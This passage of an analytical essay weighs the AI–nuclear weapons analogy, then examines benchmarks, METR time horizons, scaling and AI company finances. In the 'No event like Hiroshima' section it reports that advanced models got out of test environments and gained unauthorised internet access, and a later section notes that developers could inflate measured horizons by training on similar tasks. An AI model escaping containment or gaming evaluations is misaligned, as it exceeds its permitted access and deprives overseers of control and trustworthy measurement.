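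One of his cases is the second industrial revolution, roughly 1870 to 1914. Germany dominated chemicals, the most scientific new industry of the period, and by 1914 made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the leading industrial economy, though on the common view Germany should have come out ahead.

Ding credits the American success largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts. British engineers had pioneered many of the early machine tools, and American science was not the world's best. But American firms applied the methods they used for guns to sewing machines, then to bicycles and cars. Colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and professional societies agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws, so that a machine from one workshop could use parts from another. Electricity came too late to explain this success, because factories got most of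 its benefits after 1914.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that a country could build the best model in the world and still lose ground to a rival that makes better use of the second-best one in its factories, clinics and army depots. A lead of a few months at the frontier would then matter little. Deterrence by sabotage would also serve little purpose, since no rival could gain a decisive advantage by reaching a particular level of AI first.

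The theory has limits as a reply to Aschenbrenner. It rests on a handful of historical cases, and the United States of 1900 had other advantages, including a continental market and abundant raw materials. It explains slow changes in economic rank but does not address an invention that could suddenly disarm a rival. It also assumes that human engineers fit a new technology into each workplace. If AI agents could do that work, diffusion might take far less than decades, though employers would still have to buy new machinery and persuade staff to change how they work.

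### Gradual gains and the first bomb

A nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of material, so a bomb with half that quantity would not explode. Training a language model with half the computing power only makes it somewhat worse.

A state either has the bomb or doesn't, as Horowitz and Kahn put it, and even the oldest and crudest weapon has enormous consequences. They cite the Israeli and American strikes of 2025 on Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, which followed years of concern that Iran might build one. States don't use force to stop another country from developing its first mediocre chatbot, because the value of AI varies with its quality, like that of aircraft carriers or machine guns.

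Without a threshold, a treaty has no obvious place to draw its line. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could sort states by whether they had tested a weapon before 1967, because everyone agreed on what counted as a test. By contrast, Anthropic and a METR researcher disagreed in November 2026 over whether the company had crossed its own threshold for AI-assisted research.

Believing in a threshold can itself be dangerous, because a leader who expects one winner has a reason to cut corners or strike first. CISAC warns that equating AI with nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race.

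Still, the contrast is less sharp than Horowitz and Kahn make it. Nuclear weapons also developed in stages, and hydrogen bombs and missile submarines changed the balance of power long after the first test. Steady progress in AI can also produce sudden changes in what it can do. If a computer break-in takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each step right with probability s, the whole attack works with probability s²⁰, which rises steeply as s approaches 1.

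| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Tests of single steps would show only modest gains even as full attacks went from almost always failing to usually working. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which makes the change somewhat more gradual. Even so, a dangerous ability could appear fairly abruptly without any breakthrough in the underlying technology.

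Horowitz and Kahn also allow one exception. They write that a breakthrough to superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. They could therefore agree with Aschenbrenner about every model on sale today and disagree only about whether that breakthrough is coming.

### Copyable software and scarce material

Economists call a good "excludable" if its owner can keep others from having it. Plutonium is highly excludable. Horowitz and Kahn describe the system around the IAEA as an export cartel that supplies nuclear materials for energy and denies them to states that want weapons. A cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere.

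Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and restrictions give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop substitutes. Horowitz and Kahn therefore think that export controls only gain time, which a government must use well.

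Their less familiar argument concerns demand. If free models that are somewhat behind the best are good enough for most business, crime and core military work, such as intelligence and logistics, states would have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. Controlling the few companies at the frontier would also do little to limit the uses that matter.

Inspectors also can't detect the theft of a model's weights by taking inventory, as they can with plutonium. If a thief takes ten kilograms of plutonium, the store it came from is ten kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged.

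Nuclear secrets were easy to copy too. Hatz reports a study by the philosopher Toby Ord of how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord infers that even security that good would not keep rival AI teams far behind. The labour of producing plutonium slowed the Soviet Union after it had the design, but someone who steals a trained model needs no comparable step.

The chips to run a copied model still cost money. The Hindustan Times opinion column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* puts the price of hardware to run an advanced Chinese model that anyone can download at $300,000, and predicts that this will soon fall. Most individuals could not afford that, but a company, a criminal gang or a state could. Hatz also cites a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as a nuclear one if they concentrated on chips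 and prepared the methods in advance. Such inspections would not remove copies of models that are already public.

### How much a lead is worth

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which are free to download, were about four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949.

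To compare the two, it helps to have a measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. If the time horizon doubles every T months, a developer that is g months ahead has a time horizon longer by a factor of

2^(g/T).

Four months is close to the recent doubling time. The table also gives the result for a slower pace of seven months.

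| | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 49 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings, if T = 4 | 1 | about 12 |
| Ratio of time horizons | 2 | about 4,900 |
| Doublings, if T = 7 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Ratio of time horizons | 1.5 | 128 |

If the follower's model can do tasks that take a person one hour, then at the faster pace, the model of a leader four months ahead could do two-hour tasks. With a 49-month lead, it could do tasks of about 4,900 hours, more than two years of full-time work. A lead as long as the American nuclear monopoly would therefore be huge in AI, but the measured gap between closed and open models is small.

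The two gaps are not strictly alike, though. Only the United States had the weapon during the 49 months, so the dozen doublings have no counterpart in the 1940s. The Soviet test then ended the monopoly for good, even though the United States still had many more bombs. A four-month lag has no such end, because closed models have already improved by the time open ones reach their earlier level.

The lag also does not measure a gap between countries. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, but Epoch's estimate compares models that the public can use, and either country's government might have access to better ones. According to the Hindustan Times column, leading laboratories have advertised since April 2026 that they are holding back research models as too dangerous to release. If so, the real lead is longer than four months. Test scores can also make a trailing model look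 closer to the leaders than it is, if it was trained with those tests in mind.

For misuse, the lag matters mainly as warning time. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability by May. Four months is enough time to repair many software flaws, but very little time to prepare for a new disease. A state that wants lasting superiority would have to turn its lead into a decisive advantage within those months. Nobody knows how many doublings of the time horizon on software tasks that would take, because there is no known way to convert a longer time horizon into military power.

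### Private developers and public release

A government that builds a nuclear bomb has every reason to keep it in state custody, whereas a company that builds a language model earns money by letting other people use it. Public release is the purpose of most developers' business, not only a lapse in control. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* essay, which says the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

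Gibbons also compares the heads of a few AI companies, who decide when to release a model, to the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She grants that a launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from a model is indirect. But she thinks the analogy is a helpful warning against leaving such choices to single individuals. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and she cites polling in which most Americans are uncomfortable with the president having sole authority.

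The parallel with nuclear weapons works for the concentration of power but less well for the decision itself. A president deciding whether to launch knows that doing so would cause a catastrophe, while the worst effects of selling an AI model are uncertain. A chief executive can also withdraw the model if it stays on the company's machines, and loses money by waiting to sell it.

Commercial motives also affect whom the public believes. Tooze writes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and asked for rules on the pace of development, people immediately suspected them of trying to protect a fragile monopoly. The suspicion may be unfair, but outsiders have trouble checking it because the companies hold most of the evidence. In the nuclear case, according to Mint, the government understood the science it was involved in.

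State control would not solve everything. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* agrees that regulation was more straightforward when states developed the technology, but adds that accidents still happened. At Los Alamos, a plutonium core that staff later nicknamed the "demon core" killed two scientists in separate accidents in 1945 and 1946. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

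### No event like Hiroshima

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed what an atomic bomb could do, and AI has had no comparable demonstration. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that advanced models had got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The *Foreign Affairs* essay says that these incidents caused alarm in Washington but are unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight needs, because they did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's experience.

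The gap affects strategy as well as public opinion. Deterrence depends on the other side's estimate of its loss (L in the earlier formula). After Hiroshima, every government could picture that loss. No government has seen AI decide a war, so a threat to use it, or to stop someone else from getting it, depends on what the other side imagines the loss would be.

The lack of an AI disaster so far may mean that the danger is real but has not yet materialized, as with fission in 1939, or that it is smaller than the warnings suggest. This alone does not show which is true, but each year of wider use without a disaster should make the second explanation somewhat more likely, at least for the kinds of models now in use.

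Hiroshima did not lead to effective control by itself either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years later, and the essay argues that its admirers give it too much credit. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear states within a decade. He was wrong, but often for reasons that had little to do with inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early programmes under heavy American pressure. Israeli aircraft destroyed those of Iraq and Syria, and the expense put off Sweden and Switzerland. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to acquire it.

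Luck helped too. During the missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, while the United States planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. The nuclear order depended on superpower pressure and narrow escapes, and anyone copying it for AI would be applying it to a technology that is harder to track.

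### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general account of how AI will affect the world. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool people can control and that its effects will arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

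"AI as Normal Technology" separates several stages that forecasts of sudden change often treat as one. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations then learn to use the products and rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, which are strictest where mistakes can kill people. One example is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The developer reported good results, but an independent study found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this understandably make hospitals cautious.

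A Hindustan Times columnist gives the example of a jet engine schematic that OpenAI's Astra model drew for someone. To make the engine, a person would still have to build, equip and staff a factory, and the columnist expects that a model would repeatedly get stuck and need human help.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system has only as much power as people give it, through access to money, machines and networks. They would therefore put more effort into resilience, such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do, than into stopping the spread of models. They think non-proliferation is hard to enforce and concentrates AI in a few hands, so that a failure at one company could affect everyone.

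Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the main reply in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that these speed limits assume human researchers and adopters. If AI does the research, they say, progress could be faster than any historical precedent. They also think adoption is already faster than the theory predicts, because doctors, lawyers and programmers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise.

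METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which supports the idea that AI can speed up the first stage. But the speedup was much smaller than the productivity gains staff reported for themselves, the kind of gap Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

Their theory is least reassuring about people who can use AI without anyone's permission. A hospital must satisfy regulators and worry about lawsuits, but a criminal with a hacking tool can accept nine failures for one success. Armed forces fall somewhere in between, because they test equipment slowly in peacetime but much more hastily during a war.

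In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it came into use soon. The two camps still disagree about how likely it is that such a system will come into use soon.

### What the analogy is still good for

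Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and reviewed 43 works on the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Her main finding is that scholars often use the analogy for purposes that do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be very similar.

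One purpose of comparing AI to nuclear weapons is to borrow concepts. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares two games from Cold War strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but rivals who meet repeatedly can settle into cooperation. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Kluth thinks the AI race is closer to Chicken, because the technology changes too fast for rivals to settle into a stable pattern. His argument doesn't depend on any physical similarity between AI and a warhead.

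Hatz gives a more technical example, a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a race for patents. Unexpectedly, spending on safety can increase risk in this model, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

Failed nuclear policies offer lessons too. A treaty that froze today's ranking in AI would draw the same objection from China that the Baruch Plan drew from Moscow. Hatz also counts it as a lesson if a nuclear policy would not work for AI because software is hard to inspect. Historical precedent can make bold proposals easier to take seriously. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities, and some scholars now suggest similar control over advanced AI.

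This is a good defence of the analogy as an aid to thought, but almost any rich piece of history can supply concepts and warnings. Hatz selected only works that take lessons from the nuclear case, so her review cannot show that nuclear history is more useful than the history of aviation or finance. She also notes that historians have only one nuclear age to learn from.

The nuclear record is most useful on problems that AI shares. Separately from his theory of diffusion, Ding studied American attempts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons safer. He found that the more complex the safety technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, because explaining how it worked risked exposing secrets about the weapons. An American laboratory that wanted to show Chinese engineers how to control an AI agent could face the same difficulty, since the explanation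 might also help them build a better agent.

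## Test scores, sales and the claim of a fad

Aschenbrenner expects AI to shift power suddenly and Ding expects the shift to take decades, but both assume the technology will last. Some critics doubt all or part of this. They make three separate claims: language models have limits that more scale will not remove, investment has outrun earnings, and developers profit from talk of danger.

### Who claims what

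LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In lectures in 2023, he argued that errors accumulate as a model writes, just as they can over an agent's steps. If each fragment of text has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of 5,000 fragments stays on course less than 1% of the time. The argument assumes that the model can't recover, but newer models often notice and correct their mistakes.

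Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks must be combined with explicit symbols and rules to reason reliably. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. The computer scientist Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence, if possible at all, is many key innovations away and that "simply scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough".

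An older objection concerns knowledge that nobody writes down. *Large Language Models Are Small-Minded*, which John Arquilla and Peter Denning wrote for The National Interest when ChatGPT was new, gives carpentry and sport as examples of skills that people cannot pass on by describing them. A Hindustan Times columnist was still making much the same point in September 2026, and added that people rely on such knowledge in social settings as well as physical ones.

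These critics can all make their case without believing that language models are a fad. Newport says millions of software developers use agents every day with few problems, and he wants AI companies to focus on useful products.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, comes closest to holding all three claims in his 2025 essay *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too*. He thinks generative AI is in a bubble, suspects that language models "will soon, or have already, capped out", and calls executives' fears about their own products bluster to keep investors on board. He still expects AI as a technology to survive and sees real room for growth. Janice Quek, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, describes similar financial worries among investors in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), without saying that she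 shares them.

| Claim | Who makes it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models have limits that scale will not remove | LeCun, Marcus, Newport, MalwareTech | Models reliably solve new kinds of problem, including problems where software cannot check the answer |
| Investment has outrun earnings | MalwareTech; some of the investors Quek describes | Customers keep paying prices that cover all the costs, data centres included |
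| Developers profit from talk of danger | MalwareTech | Developers give warnings that cost them money, and people with nothing to sell confirm the danger |

### Problems the models had not seen

MalwareTech used to test models with an old puzzle in which a traveller must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. Early models solved it easily because the solution appeared many times in their training data, but they gave wrong answers when he replaced the wolf with a lion. Later models solved the altered version too. He suspects that developers patched that particular weakness, and says reasoning is hard to test because people publish the answers soon after the problems.

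ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, deals with this by keeping problems private. It puts a model into small interactive worlds, like simple video games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these worlds. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

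On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model can keep in view. The 62.7% score came from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare all models. The other harness used features OpenAI designed for managing long records of past moves. A large part of the performance therefore depends on ordinary software around the network, which gives Marcus's view some support. But the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models had reached their limit by August 2025.

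AI scores have also risen on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and 43 remained in Tier 4. Errors in the problems may have lowered the early scores, but they could hardly explain the whole rise from 5% to 97.6%.

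"Where are all the major LLM discoveries?" MalwareTech asked in 2025. By late November 2026, the commentator Mowshowitz was reporting in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, and Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. No human could have refereed the first version, but mathematicians mainly need to confirm that the statement proved is the Riemann Hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption. One commentator's report isn't enough to confirm either point. If the proof holds, MalwareTech's objection no longer applies to mathematics, though Marcus can fairly point out that a system of explicit symbols and rules did the checking.

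#### Did scale do it?

OpenAI has published figures that bear directly on the scaling claim. They convert a model's average score at predicting text, the first stage of training, into a measure called perplexity, which is

e^(average score).

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every correct fragment a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.

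In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz sees little difference in the data between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to the later stages of training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first stage of training then began improving again with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is huge. The researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on, and models that divide text into fragments differently are hard to compare.

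If Mowshowitz is right, the plateau that critics saw in 2025 was real, but they were wrong to infer that the products would stop improving, because developers had already found another way to improve them. Newport's statement about "simply scaling" may be true, but it matters less now that no leading company relies on scaling the first stage alone.

### Half the time is not most of the time

ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath show whether a model can solve a problem, but not how long it can work on an ordinary job. METR's time horizons address this. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

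1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where h is the 50% time horizon and k says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later found that its method had overstated the values for recent models by up to 20%, which makes little difference to a sixtyfold increase.

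After that, models became too capable for the test to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test. The test had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time rather than measured it. In spring 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, but its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable.

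Small samples had also been a problem for shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum critique, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested on only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from hacking contests. A model that could do 40% of such tasks would fail all six about one time in twenty. The critique also says that descriptions of the tasks are public, so a developer who wanted a longer measured horizon could train on similar tasks.

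Even a perfectly measured 50% horizon is weak evidence of whether anyone can rely on the model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon of the same early Mythos at 4 hours. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. If it is exactly 16, k equals 1 and the curve gives these values.

| Success rate wanted | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
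| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last two rows extend the curve beyond what METR claims for it, but they show why people can disagree about the same model. The 16-hour figure is relevant to a programmer who can test the result and try again, while the 10-minute figure is relevant to someone who wants to leave a model in charge of payments with nobody checking.

### What the tests miss

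Test scores can understate or overstate what a model can do. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming, consists of 500 real software problems, each with tests that decide whether a fix works. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which made them look better, and no one can say how far the two errors cancel out.

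A deeper problem is that benchmarks usually need answers that software can mark. Developers also train models on such tasks, so tests and training favour the same skills. In November 2026, METR tried to avoid this with a new set of tasks, including longer ones and some that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them to evaluate public models on work relevant to AI research. Performance on some tasks kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

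This is the best current evidence for the sceptics. It supports a narrower claim than LeCun's or MalwareTech's, namely that language models improve fastest where a machine can check the answer and are still poor at judging what is worth doing. It is unclear whether this gap is permanent or temporary, because METR has only just begun to measure it.

Real work is messier than either kind of test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often agents finish research tasks by themselves. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

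Naam uses these figures, and similar ones from Google, to dispute forecasts based on benchmarks. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates from test scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the test-score estimates three or four times as long as his.

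The data also suggest that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty in real work. OpenAI's agents fail one in five 16-minute tasks but finish nearly half of those lasting two to four hours. Presumably some short tasks depend on knowledge that only the person asking has, which the agent could not gain by working longer.

Naam is less convincing on the trend. He says that the real-world horizon at 80% grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. But the rise from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success. If k were 1, the 50% horizon would also have nearly tripled, doubling about every four and a half months, which is close to METR's pace. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming dependable at short ones. Their unreliability limits how far they can replace people, but their progress on long tasks would be surprising if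 the technology had stopped improving.

### Revenue and costs

Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who regard AI as normal technology prefer market indicators to the views of people in the industry. The best market data come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October. An outside auditor must check the annual accounts in such a filing, but not the figures for part of a year.

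Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion alongside this. Financial Express explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, recorded because investors held notes that they could turn into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The charge took no cash out of the business, so the size of the loss does not prove there is a bubble.

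The operating result excludes that charge, so it is a better guide to whether prices cover costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.1 billion in 2025 and $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026.

OpenAI has not published accounts. Public information about its third quarter comes from unnamed people who described a call with investors to Bloomberg and The Information. The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's story as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and PYMNTS relayed The Information's report in *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

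| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | $2.09 |
| Standing of the figures | Stated by the company, no audit required | Unnamed sources |

The two companies have counted revenue differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. People drop a fad when they have to pay its full cost, but Anthropic's customers are paying nearly all of it and spending more. By the company's own measure, those who were already customers a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. The number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900.

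OpenAI's position is weaker. It spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns, and it has been cutting prices. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of weekly users, which implies that nearly 1.2 billion people use it each week and more than a billion of them pay nothing. Nobody knows how many of these people would stay at a price that covered the cost, though advertising might cover the cost of serving some of them.

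Annualised revenue, the most quoted figure, is also the least reliable, because it multiplies a recent month or so up to a year. In late September a press report with unnamed sources put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, yet revenue of $10 billion in a quarter comes to only $40 billion a year. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that the $70 billion figure later became $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and that the quarter was running almost 20% below OpenAI's internal projections. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) reports, from an unnamed source, that OpenAI had given investors a projection of $70 billion by the end of the year. Two flat months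 don't make a trend, but growth can't stop for long if the company is to meet that projection.

#### Promises to spend

The claim that investment has outrun earnings is strongest when it concerns the future. Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). That is thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The company is in no danger of running out of money soon, since only $70.7 billion falls due within a year and it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before it raised about $100 billion more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for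 what it has already ordered. If the commitments fell evenly over seven years, they would cost about $129 billion a year, nearly twice its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

Anthropic's income is also concentrated. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many large customers can leave when they like, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Google, Nvidia and Microsoft all bought shares in Anthropic's private placement and also supply it with chips or computing. Some of the money they invest therefore returns to them as sales, which can make demand look stronger than it is.

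Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The Financial Times added up the figures from the companies' stated plans. If the equipment lasted five years on average, depreciation on a single year's purchases would cost $145 billion a year, before electricity, staff or profit. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $108 billion a year in the third quarter. The comparison is crude, because the four companies also use data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and earn money from AI themselves, but it shows how much further sales must grow.

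MalwareTech shrewdly explains why sensible companies would spend like this. A rival that built AGI first could take most of their business, and the spending is insurance against that. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion would lose $2 trillion if this happened. Spending $100 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than five percentage points. A company could therefore spend enormous sums even if it thought AGI would probably not arrive. The size of the investment reflects executives' fears as well as the sales they expect, so it is poor evidence that the technology works.

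#### How many firms use it

The US Census Bureau, which has nothing to sell, regularly asks both technology companies and ordinary businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate of half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five more years to reach 50%.

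The series is evidence against a fad, since use is still rising nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, but it doesn't show a sudden transformation either. It counts each firm once, whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or the whole business depends on agents, so it doesn't capture the growth in spending by heavy users that appears in Anthropic's accounts.

### What happens if the bubble bursts

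In the mid-1840s, British investors speculated heavily in railway shares. In 1846 alone, Parliament passed 263 acts for new railway companies, which planned about 9,500 miles of route. Promoters never built about a third of the lines, and railway shares had lost more than half their value by 1850. Many families lost their savings. Yet the boom left the country with thousands of miles of track that carried passengers and freight for generations.

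Investors correctly expected railways to be important but paid too much for the shares, and the same could easily happen with AI. A share price depends on expected profits many years ahead, how many rivals will divide them, and the mood of the market. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. That fall did not reflect a similar drop in Claude's usefulness. For the same reason, the jump in Anthropic's shares on their first day of trading is not evidence against the critics' view.

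The comparison is too favourable to AI in one respect. Victorian railway track was still in use decades after the crash, but AI chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so data centres would lose their value much sooner if funding stopped. The knowledge of how to train models would last, as would the models people have already downloaded, and these would be enough to keep language models in everyday use. A crash would therefore weaken the argument that AI is becoming a superweapon, which depends on ever larger budgets, more than it would strengthen the argument that language models are a fad.

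### Talk of danger as a sales pitch

MalwareTech thinks executives who worry aloud about their software killing everyone are advertising its power. Newport agrees with him about the technology but doubts this explanation. The more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he believes they are sincere. He considers their sincerity the real danger because it makes them reckless.

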